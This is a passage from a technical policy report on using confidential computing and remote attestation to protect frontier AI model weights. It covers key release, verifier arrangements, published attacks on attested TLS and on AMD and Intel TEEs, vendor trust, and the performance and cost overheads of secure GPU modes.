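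4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights key with that public key and sends it back.

Only the private key inside the TEE can decrypt the reply, so the host that relays it cannot read it. Many systems also encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second key that never leaves the key service. The key service then has to decrypt only a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights.

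The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted route described earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the accelerator obtains the key itself and the CPU only forwards encrypted data. This would remove the CPU from the trusted computing base for the weights, but it needs an accelerator that can handle key release by itself.

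The design also includes a provisioning procedure and a separate build environment. The provisioning procedure encrypts the weights before deployment, so the developer can keep them in ordinary cloud storage. That storage still needs some protection, because a thief could copy the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak. The build environment turns source code into the program for the TEE and calculates the program's expected measurement.

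The program is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many different models. A regulator could therefore approve the loader once and not have to approve it again for several model releases. Enforcing a rule about which model is running would also require a hash of the weights.

A developer can run the key service on its own machine to stop an intruder in its cloud account from editing the provider's key policy. The developer then has to secure a connection across the internet and write its own code to check attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a false report through. Wherever the key service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs the weights. That would suit a model on a few servers that rarely restart, but a public service with thousands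 of servers would need the key service online almost constantly.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features, use attestation mainly to protect users' data. The user's phone verifies the server and sends the request only if the server passes. Phones can't each maintain a list of approved software, so they depend on what the company publishes. Apple puts the software for its servers in a public log, and Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines. Public logs also make it harder for a company to serve altered software to one targeted user.

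Apple's and Meta's systems differ in whom the user must trust for the hardware. Apple built its service on its own chips, so its users rely on one company for both hardware and software. Meta uses AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, so it could not forge a report without finding a flaw in those chips or getting help from their makers.

### Who checks the report

A developer protecting its own weights can act as the verifier without building everything itself. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, a FOSDEM talk, includes code samples that use both open-source tools and commercial services such as Microsoft Azure Attestation.

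If the cloud provider runs the verification service, it vouches for its own machines. An outside verifier removes that conflict of interest, but *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) points out that customers of public clouds still depend on the provider for the machine's identifier and location.

Chip vendors also offer verification. Secret Network Foundation announced in May 2026 that its confidential virtual machines would come with Intel Trust Authority, a service in which Intel checks the report and signs the result. The foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) presents Intel as an independent party with no stake in running the workload. Intel is independent of the host, but customers already rely on it to make the CPU and certify its keys, so using its verification service increases their dependence on it. For a rule, it is more useful that the same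 machine can return several results, each under a different policy, so the developer, an auditor and a regulator could each set their own conditions.

An auditor could be a company that already checks identities online. DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, is working with Google Cloud to vouch for workloads there, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). Its signature would give customers a second check, but that check would still depend on evidence from the same chips.

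A regulator could run the key service and refuse the key to any server that fails attestation. This would give it real control, but an outage at the regulator could stop the developer from restarting its servers, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a new place to look for keys. The regulator's staff would also have to approve every urgent security patch quickly. A more practical arrangement leaves key release with the developer and lets the regulator send its own attestation challenges at unpredictable times. Gloria Z notes that a company could let an outside auditor request attestations from all its deployments without showing the auditor any user data. The regulator would need its own list of approved measurements, because with the developer's list it could only confirm that the servers ran the software the developer chose.

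### How verification fails

Most failures in practice come from gaps around the attestation. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system before launch, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It deliberately left the other eight unfixed, which Trail of Bits had rated low-severity or informational.

One serious problem was that the system read some of its settings after the CPU had taken the measurement. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load extra code, perhaps to record every message, and the attestation would still have matched. The system also accepted tables describing the machine's hardware from the host without measuring them. A hostile host could have listed a fake device in them to gain access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables during start-up, so that tampering changes the measurement.

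Model files can cause the same problem. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), Trail of Bits' full audit, lists models stored as "pickle files" among its findings. Pickle is a Python format whose files can run code when a program opens them. If the measurement covers the loader but not the model file, someone could add code to the model file without changing the measurement.

Because the report looks normal in all these cases, a verifier can't find the gap by reading it. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means feeding the system bad inputs on purpose. A tester can change one setting at a time and confirm that the measurement changes or the program refuses to start. A rule could require these test results alongside the attestation.

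Software can also change after start-up. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, note that attestation for confidential virtual machines is limited to measurements taken at start-up. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour later and replaces part of the program, a new report will still contain the original measurement. More frequent reports therefore don't help unless something also measures later changes. Developers can reduce the risk by removing tools an intruder would use, such as remote logins and software installers, and by regularly restarting servers from a clean copy.

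Stale reports are easier to detect, because a tester can replay an old report and check that the verifier rejects it. WhatsApp's early reports contained no random number or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a single TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely. Meta responded by including a random number from the user's connection in the reports. In slides from April, Sardar (2026) still listed Meta's system as lacking fresh evidence. Meta's updated specification uses a separate random number for the attestation.

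A key service can also release the key too early. If a server starts loading weights before the check finishes, it has them for a time even if it then fails the check. The tester can detect this by looking in the logs for a decryption before an approval. The tester should also request the key from a TEE in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service releases it, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside a TEE as well.

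Even a perfect measurement may identify a program that nobody can trace to its source code. An auditor reads source code, but the server runs a binary, which a compiler has translated from that code for the machine. A developer who builds the binary alone could add something that the auditor never saw. In a reproducible build, two parties compile the same code separately and compare the results, which should match bit for bit. Both the program and the packaged image that contains it must be reproducible. Trail of Bits reported that Meta's images were not, and that full reproducibility remained difficult despite progress.

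If a build isn't reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, or a trusted outside service can compile the program and sign a record of the code it used. Using such a service is much easier, but an attacker who takes it over could alter the program unnoticed.

### Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

All these checks assume that the verifier is communicating with the machine that produced the report. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has found that many systems fail to ensure this.

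The research concerns attested TLS, a variant of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its identity with a certificate during the opening exchange, or handshake. Attested TLS adds the TEE's report so the client also learns what the server is running.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a related proposal called TLS-a, which both replace the server's certificate with attestation evidence. The client can verify that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right software, but not whose TEE it is. This allows a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the connection to a different server running the same software.

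The designs assume that every genuine TEE running the right program is equally trustworthy. This assumption fails if someone has compromised a single TEE anywhere in the world, because attackers can divert other people's connections to it. A developer could then release its weights to a machine in an attacker's possession, even if the developer's own servers are well guarded. The sample policy prevents this by accepting only listed machines.

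Other researchers assumed that developers had already solved diversion and studied relay attacks, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of seven ways to tie a report to a connection. The methods put different values in the report, including random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a secret derived early in the handshake, and combinations of them. The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, and found that all seven allowed relay attacks.

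The faulty assumption is that the private key for the connection never leaves the TEE. The CPU signs whatever value the virtual machine puts in the report, without checking how the virtual machine made its key or whether anyone else has a copy. A software bug or poor random numbers could expose the key without invalidating the report. The researchers cite AMD processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but do not claim that this flaw broke any particular attested connection.

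SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* conflates the two attacks. The seven methods and the vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 (severity 7.5 out of 10) belong to the relay research. The following table shows where the affected projects stood in September 2026, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues.

| Project | Response and status |
|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed its specification; the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
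| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published two security advisories, one critical; the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March and two critical ones in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Archived the affected code and moved to attestation after the handshake |

Cocos AI publicly accepted the relay finding in its *TLS and TEEs*. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic describe Cocos AI's redesigned connection, which ties the attestation report to the specific session.

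Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and did not break the hardware or remote attestation. That is correct, so developers can fix the problem with software. But a patient whose medical questions go to the wrong machine loses their privacy regardless of which layer was at fault.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its severity score is higher than those of several chip flaws. This comparison is not very persuasive, because two physical attacks in their list have no score.

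The key release in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is less exposed than an ordinary attested connection because the key service encrypts the weights key with the public key in the attestation. Someone who intercepts the connection gets only an encrypted message. The developer still loses the weights if the matching private key leaks or if the service accepts an attestation report from a compromised machine.

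The main standards effort is in SEAT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. According to SC Media, the group is making formal verification, the mathematical checking of protocols, part of its work. The original proposal, for attestation during the handshake, was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. Sardar and others propose attesting after the handshake instead, when both ends share secrets that the attestation report can include. Trail of Bits recommends a similar approach, but Sardar said in a talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that the formal analysis of the new proposal was still in progress.

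Other researchers have suggested fixes that need fewer changes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest the server's part of the session key and hold back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, without modifying existing applications. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a separate security chip to tie a virtual machine to a known machine in a data centre, though customers must trust the provider to issue that chip's certificates honestly.

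*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a client can reject a genuine TEE that belongs to someone else. It treats an attestation report tied to the server's certificate as robust against relay attacks, whereas Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found that tying the report to the server's public key was not enough. The two disagree mostly about whether to plan for a leaked private key. A rule for frontier weights should do so, because the developer may never find out about the leak.

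Because the standard is unfinished, a drafter should avoid naming a protocol. The rule could require each report to be tied to secrets of the current connection and to an identified machine, and let the developer choose the method.

### Trust in the companies that make the chips

Every check described so far ends with a certificate from a chip vendor. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre explains in its *Technology brief* that the trusted computing base should be as small as possible, but no customer can remove the chip from it. A customer can inspect its own software, but cannot see how AMD, Intel or NVIDIA designed a chip, what the factory added, or who had access to the keys.

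This objection is serious for governments that don't trust a foreign vendor. A European regulator that checks reports from American chips has to assume that no American agency can make the vendor certify a false key. In a July talk, Sardar (2026) gave this dependence as an example of broken European sovereignty. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

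Supporters can reply that the same governments already run their ministries on American processors, so attestation does not make that dependence worse, and it does help against criminals and curious employees. This reply is good enough for a rule against theft, but it is weak for a treaty, because the vendor's own government may be the one suspected of cheating. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country.

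ANSSI advises customers to avoid a provider's shared infrastructure if they can't trust the provider, and to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware instead. This reduces their reliance on the provider but not on the chip vendor.

Open designs address part of that problem. The OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square projects publish their designs for security chips, some of which are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Experts can look for flaws or hidden functions in a published design before anyone relies on it. But these projects cover only the small component that holds keys and checks start-up software, and a modern GPU is vastly larger. Buyers also need a way to confirm that the factory did not alter the published design.

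Another proposal is for the acceptance policy to require signatures from independent keys in the CPU, the GPU and a separate security chip whose maker is in another country, so that a forger would need help from all three companies. The sample policy already uses separate signatures from AMD and NVIDIA, but both companies are American. The third chip can record what the server loads at start-up, but it has no access to the CPU's internals, so it can't check whether the memory encryption works.

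Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip. The vendor then doesn't need to create and install the key. Someone still has to record which key belongs to which chip, and the verifier has to trust that record.

A regulator could do some of this now by keeping its own register. Inspectors would record each chip's public key when the servers arrive, and the regulator would then accept only reports signed with those keys. If a government later pressured the vendor into certifying a new key, the regulator would reject reports signed with it. The register would need updating whenever new firmware changed a chip's signing key, and it would not protect against a vendor that had secretly kept copies of the chips' original secrets.

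## Counting the cost in speed, money and operations

Attestation takes negligible time for a server that runs for weeks between restarts. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, measured about 1.2 seconds to attest one confidential virtual machine and its GPU, with the verifier on the same machine to exclude network delays. The secure mode's ongoing slowdown comes from moving data while the job runs.

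### Where the slowdown comes from

The most detailed breakdown comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in the technology. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, they ran the same jobs with the secure mode on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They found that the secure mode had almost no effect on the GPUs' arithmetic but slowed nearly all data transfers to and from the chip.

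Encrypting data and copying it through the bounce buffer cut the transfer speed between the CPU and a GPU from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5 in one test, partly because a single CPU core does all the encryption for each GPU. Loading a trillion-parameter model onto eight GPUs means sending 125 gigabytes to each, which would take about 36 seconds at the lower speed instead of 2.4. The weights then stay in GPU memory, so this delay occurs only when the server starts up.

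A more persistent slowdown comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. The secure mode encrypts these too, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the time per step rose from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands and submitting it as one, which reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test.

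Ordinary serving software also saves time by copying one step's results to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In secure mode, the GPU must wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid restored the overlap by moving the copy to a separate worker program, but the widely used serving programs did not yet include this change.

Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. On the B200s it reduced NVLink's speed by 11% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and made very small messages take about four times as long. (The paper gives a 10% loss for operations that combine data from several GPUs, but its own raw figures work out at 13% and 16%.)

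A job slows only slightly in the secure mode if it does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it moves. Suppose the secure mode makes transfers five times slower. A step with 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of transfers grows from 101 to 105 milliseconds, a 4% increase, but a step with 10 milliseconds of each grows from 20 to 60 milliseconds, three times as long. Larger batches usually help because the GPU processes several requests together, so the fixed overhead of each step takes up a smaller share of the time.

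### Inference on one GPU

Some studies report the slowdown as a percentage of the ordinary mode's speed, and others as a percentage of the secure mode's speed. If the ordinary mode produces 100 tokens per second and the secure mode 80, the first method gives 20% and the second 25%. The figures below use the first method wherever the data allow.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an ETH Zurich study, gives the lowest independent estimate, based on tests with a rented H100 on Microsoft's cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, measured larger losses on Google's cloud under a steady flow of requests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

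*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a workload with heavy data transfer. A single H100 switched among three models, so the server repeatedly sent 16 to 27 gigabytes of weights through the encrypted route.

| Study | GPU | Model size | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 NVL | 7 billion parameters | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4% to 7.5% |
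| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | 10 requests per second; batch size not given | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 30 billion | 5 requests per second; batch size not given | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL | 8 billion | Batch size 1 | About 39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL | 8 billion | Batch size 64 | About 26% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion | Various batch sizes, with model swapping | 31% to 41% |

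The figures for Schambach and colleagues are conversions, because their reported overheads of 62.8% and 35.0% match their measured delays between tokens only if they used the secure mode as the baseline. Their team included employees of the cloud provider STACKIT and of Scontain, whose software they were testing, so the study is not fully independent.

Even without swapping, models of nearly the same size lost between 4% and 39% of their speed. Software probably explains most of the difference. Schambach and colleagues used 8-bit weights and a highly tuned serving program, which shorten each step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of it. A regulator should be suspicious of any single figure for the slowdown from the secure mode, even a low one.

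Secure mode can also reduce the number of customers a server can handle at once, which average losses may not show. The 30-billion-parameter model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in secure mode and about 40 in ordinary mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. In their steady-flow tests, the first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

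Better software may remove much of the slowdown from confidential computing. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that a research system called PipeLLM achieved nearly normal throughput on models of up to 175 billion parameters. PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance.

The vendor's tests had similar results. With unmodified software, an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput at 16 to 64 simultaneous requests. With the modified software, a 72-billion-parameter model lost almost no throughput at up to 32 requests, though throughput fell 6.5% for one combination of input and output lengths.

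Asad and Grunseid also say that the secure mode does not increase energy use, but their measurements show only that the GPU draws less power while it waits. In the unmodified test with 64 requests, the GPU drew 543 watts in secure mode instead of 687, but it produced so many fewer tokens that each one took about 29% more energy.

### Several GPUs and training

The detailed measurements of NVIDIA's encrypted NVLink come from NVIDIA itself. The main inference test ran a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight B200 GPUs, with 32 simultaneous requests.

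| Job on eight B200s | Load | Cost of the secure mode (vendor's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% of throughput |
| Inference, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14% of throughput |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | Batch size not given | 13% longer per step |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | Batch size not given | 24% longer per step |
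| Training, mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | Batch size not given | 11% longer per step |

Short answers lose more speed because the GPUs exchange most data while reading the prompt, and that stage takes up less of the total time when the answer is long. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5%, because fewer GPUs had to exchange data, and kept 94% of the throughput.

The paper's summary reports a 10% to 13% performance loss for training and omits the 24% result. That result should be treated with caution, because the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even with the secure mode off, which suggests poor tuning. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA reports a low single-digit loss for inference, so the most favourable multi-GPU figures come from companies that benefit from adoption.

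*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, found far larger slowdowns for training, but with a different kind of encryption. NVIDIA had not released a suitable driver, so the team wrote its own software to encrypt the links between GPUs. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, an older language model trained with a batch size of one on each GPU.

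GPUs in training usually exchange gradients around a ring. With *n* GPUs and *k* exchanges per training step, each GPU must perform this many encryptions and decryptions:

operations = 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which took 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. Blackwell encrypts NVLink in dedicated hardware, so these results are a poor guide to the slowdown on a Blackwell server. They are more relevant to traffic between servers, which developers still have to encrypt themselves.

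None of these studies tests full fine-tuning of a large model separately. Full fine-tuning exchanges gradients just as training does, so the vendor's 11% to 13% loss is a reasonable first guess for one server. Methods that train only a small set of added weights should lose less because they exchange less data.

There are no known published measurements of confidential computing in a frontier-scale training run, or in any run on more than eight GPUs with NVIDIA's encrypted links. The main unknown is the network between servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential machines with one H100 each, compared with 40 in ordinary mode, because the data has to pass through the CPU.

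As a rough calculation, suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter example spreads each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. Each GPU holds about 16 gigabytes of gradients and sends roughly twice that in every 25-second step. Sending the data would take 0.8 seconds at 40 gigabytes per second and more than 10 seconds at 3 gigabytes per second. If none of the extra time overlapped with arithmetic, the run would take nearly 40% longer. Newer hardware and careful scheduling should reduce the delay, but a slowdown that is small on one server could still be large across 1,250.

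### What the overhead would add to the 10,000-GPU run

At the assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, the 289-day example run costs about $139 million. The dollar figures below change in proportion to that rate. As a rough check, *Confidential LLM Inference* puts the price of an H100 NVL at about $30,000, or $0.86 per hour over four years, before servers, electricity, buildings and profit.

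The developer can accept a later finish or buy more GPUs to keep the original date. The last column uses the $30,000 price and assumes the run speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Extra running time | Extra days | Extra rental at $2 per GPU-hour | Extra GPUs to finish on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | $2.8 million | 200, costing $6 million |
| 5% | 14 | $6.9 million | 500, costing $15 million |
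| 15% | 43 | $20.8 million | 1,500, costing $45 million |

These rows show extra time. A 15% loss of throughput would add slightly more, about 51 days, because the cluster would run at 85% of its normal speed.

If the vendor's figure of an 11% to 13% slowdown for 16-bit training held across the whole cluster, the run would take 32 to 38 days longer and cost $15 million to $18 million more. A company that can afford a $139 million run can probably afford the extra cost, but it may care much more about releasing its model a month late. This is a reason to apply the rule to every competing developer at once, because a company that adopted the secure mode alone would be the only one delayed.

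Inference adds a continuing expense. A service that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more servers, and one that loses 15% needs about 18% more. A developer can reduce this expense by improving its software, so a temporary exemption would be easier to justify than a permanent one.

### Costs that benchmarks miss

Engineers lose some of the tools they use to find slowdowns. The secure mode blocks profilers and makes one of the GPU's standard timers unreliable; it sometimes returns negative durations. Programs that use this timer to choose the fastest method can then choose a slower one. In an early test by Asad and Grunseid, leftover state on a GPU made a 2% loss look like 16%, and they had to reboot between later tests to get clean results.

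Confidential computing also makes some hardware features unavailable. On the B200 server, the switches could no longer send one message to several GPUs at once. The lack of direct network access to GPU memory makes it harder to use separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers, as some large services do. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, reports that the firm could not divide an H100 on Google Cloud into smaller isolated parts. A customer who needs only a fraction of a GPU may therefore have to rent a whole one.

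Responding to a break-in is also likely to be harder. Investigators often copy a server's memory to learn what an intruder was running, but the host cannot read a TEE's memory. Schambach and colleagues also turned off memory copying inside the virtual machine so an administrator could not use it to steal data. An operator would need to decide in advance which logs the TEE should send, encrypted, to a separate machine.

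Key management adds the risk of an outage at the key service. If an outage stopped the example cluster completely, it would waste $20,000 an hour at the assumed rental price. CENSUS describes an alternative that needs no outside service because it ties the key to the virtual machine's measured state. But the developer then cannot revoke the key remotely, even if an intruder takes over the machine.

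Updates need more testing because the CPU, GPU and drivers must all work together. CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than Google's setup supported, and the virtual machine crashed. Security rules can therefore require an operator to run a recent version that the secure mode does not yet support. A rule should allow a short, fixed period for testing updates, with a faster process for flaws that attackers are already using.

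Requiring confidential computing limits a developer's choice of machines, because only some hardware supports it. In April 2025, Google offered confidential H100s only through a private preview. More providers support them now, but Wang and colleagues report that Google's confidential H100 service requires one machine type, which has a single GPU. A developer that has ordered thousands of ordinary H100s may not be able to switch them all to confidential mode.

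These burdens fall most heavily on small providers, because much of the work costs about the same regardless of cluster size. If the staff and testing needed for secure operation cost $1 million a year, that would be less than 1% of the cost of the example run, but as much as renting 57 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each. *AI Security Priorities* names integration, organisational capacity and cost among the barriers that delay security measures even after a technical solution exists.

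A small company can sometimes avoid confidential GPUs by running its model on a protected CPU. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *Confidential LLM Inference*, confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as protected CPUs at small batch sizes, but CPUs lost that advantage at a batch size of 128. Protected CPUs are little help with a covered model, since *LLMs in Cloud* reports that models of 70 billion parameters already need a GPU. A small provider that hosts a licensed copy of a frontier model would probably have to buy the secure service from a larger one, which would make the cloud market more concentrated. Regulators could reduce this dependence by funding tested, openly published configurations that small providers can copy.

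## Testing against attacks by a hostile host

A developer that uses confidential computing needs it to protect the workload from the machine's operator. Researchers test this by acting as the operator. They control a server's hypervisor, and sometimes its start-up firmware, and try to read or change a confidential virtual machine without tampering with the hardware. In 2025 and 2026 they succeeded several times against both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

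TEEs are still useful despite these results, because the same attacker can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory without any research. But a rule has to allow for occasional failures in the protection, and for the weeks or months that vendors and operators then need to repair it.

### Fabricked

*FABRICKED*, a 2026 paper by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich, describes an attack on SEV-SNP that corrupts the protection while the server is switching it on.

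A modern AMD server chip consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. When part of the chip reads or writes an address, the fabric looks up whether to send the request to memory or to a device, such as a USB controller. AMD's security processor sets the routing rules for memory and locks them. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets the rules for devices, and should then have the security processor lock those too.

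SEV-SNP's design assumes that this firmware may be hostile, since the cloud provider or the motherboard's maker controls it. However, the security processor never checked that the device rules were locked. After the researchers removed the firmware's request to lock them, the host could change the rules later.

This is harmful because the fabric checks the device rules first when it handles the security processor's requests, even those meant for memory. A hostile host can therefore divert the security processor's writes so that they never reach memory.

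The attack diverts the writes that set up the table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The security processor is supposed to fill this table with safe values when SEV-SNP starts. The fabric discards the values, but the security processor gets no error and reports success. The table still holds what the host put there beforehand, so the host can keep editing it.

A host that controls the table can turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that has already passed attestation, then read and write all of its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and the victim cannot detect failed attempts. In 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. The host can also start a malicious program and give it the approved program's measurement. This worked every time. A key service that checked only the measurement would then give the malicious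 program the key to the weights.

The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for the older ones. They did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. Operators of those older servers should assume they need the update.

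The attacker also has to replace the start-up firmware and restart the server. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would stop many remote intruders. This requirement is a much weaker obstacle for a large cloud provider, which often has its own motherboards.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw on 3 August 2025. AMD released corrected firmware for its main server chips between 26 November and 15 December, and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. The researchers had recommended that the security processor check the lock, or set it itself, before starting SEV-SNP. They could not tell whether also fixing the routing would require new chips.

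Other recent flaws resemble Fabricked. In October 2025 AMD disclosed one that let an administrator write to the ownership table during set-up, and Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists Zen 3, 4 and 5 servers as affected. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor could change the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as its power controller, and so make the security processor write values the attacker had chosen. They reported this in September 2025 and published in May 2026.

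These findings do not show that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel does not document them, whereas AMD has published some of its firmware's source code. They note that Google's engineers considered hostile start-up firmware when reviewing TDX and found no weakness, but also complained about missing documentation. A rule that ranked vendors by their number of known flaws would favor those that disclose less about their products.

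### Errors while the virtual machine is running

Even if the protection starts correctly, the chip can mishandle a virtual machine later. Cloud providers often move running virtual machines between servers for maintenance, which is called live migration. To move a confidential virtual machine, the hardware has to export its whole protected state without letting the host read it.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google engineers carried out in 2025 with Intel's help. One flaw allowed the host to change a virtual machine's status from "migratable" to "debug", which exposed everything in its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the host could do this after attestation, when the developer's secrets were already inside the virtual machine. Intel has patched this flaw and four others, according to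 CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*. The reviewers also listed 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

A separate review by Microsoft and Intel, which concentrated on features Intel had added in TDX 1.5, including live migration, confirmed six flaws. Three broke TDX's basic security guarantee by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take full control of the TDX module. A developer that doesn't need migration can avoid some of this risk by having its key service refuse any virtual machine marked as migratable.

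*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on AMD chips that exploits simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. If the host runs one stream while a confidential virtual machine runs the other, the host can shift the virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a program's current working data is. A program with the wrong stack pointer may act on the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction. The team used the flaw to recover a private key, bypass a password check and gain administrator rights inside protected machines. An older attack, CacheWarp, also corrupted running programs, by undoing recent changes to memory.

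AMD has released mitigations for StackWarp, but the researchers conclude that leaving SMT on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity. AMD's attestation report shows whether SMT is on, so a key service can withhold keys from servers that use it. Turning SMT off should slow an AI server less than most servers, since the GPUs do most of the arithmetic. Operators would still need to measure the slowdown, because the CPU encrypts the GPUs' traffic.

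### Leakage through access patterns and counters

Some attacks work even when the protection has no flaws. A confidential virtual machine shares caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and other hardware with the host, so the host can observe traces of the virtual machine's activity.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used traces of memory accesses to reconstruct users' questions to language models. Before a model processes a question, a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a table and replaces it with a number. The host can't read the question, but it can see which parts of the table the tokenizer accesses. Because the table's layout is public, the host can work out the words from the sequence of accesses.

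The tokenizer runs on the CPU, so a patient's medical question can leak before it reaches the GPU's protected memory. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel server chips the team tested. In November 2025, the team warned Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Intel excludes this kind of leakage from the protections it claims for TDX, so developers can't count on a firmware update to remove it. The researchers built a replacement tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the user types. It handled Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with what they considered an acceptable slowdown. They also suggest monitoring from inside the virtual machine for the unusual rate of memory faults that the attack causes.

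Performance counters leak information too. *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) found 228 kinds of counter event that a hypervisor could read from SEV-SNP machines, and used them to follow a program's decisions one instruction at a time on fully patched systems. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) extracted memory from TDX machines at 52.6 bits per second.

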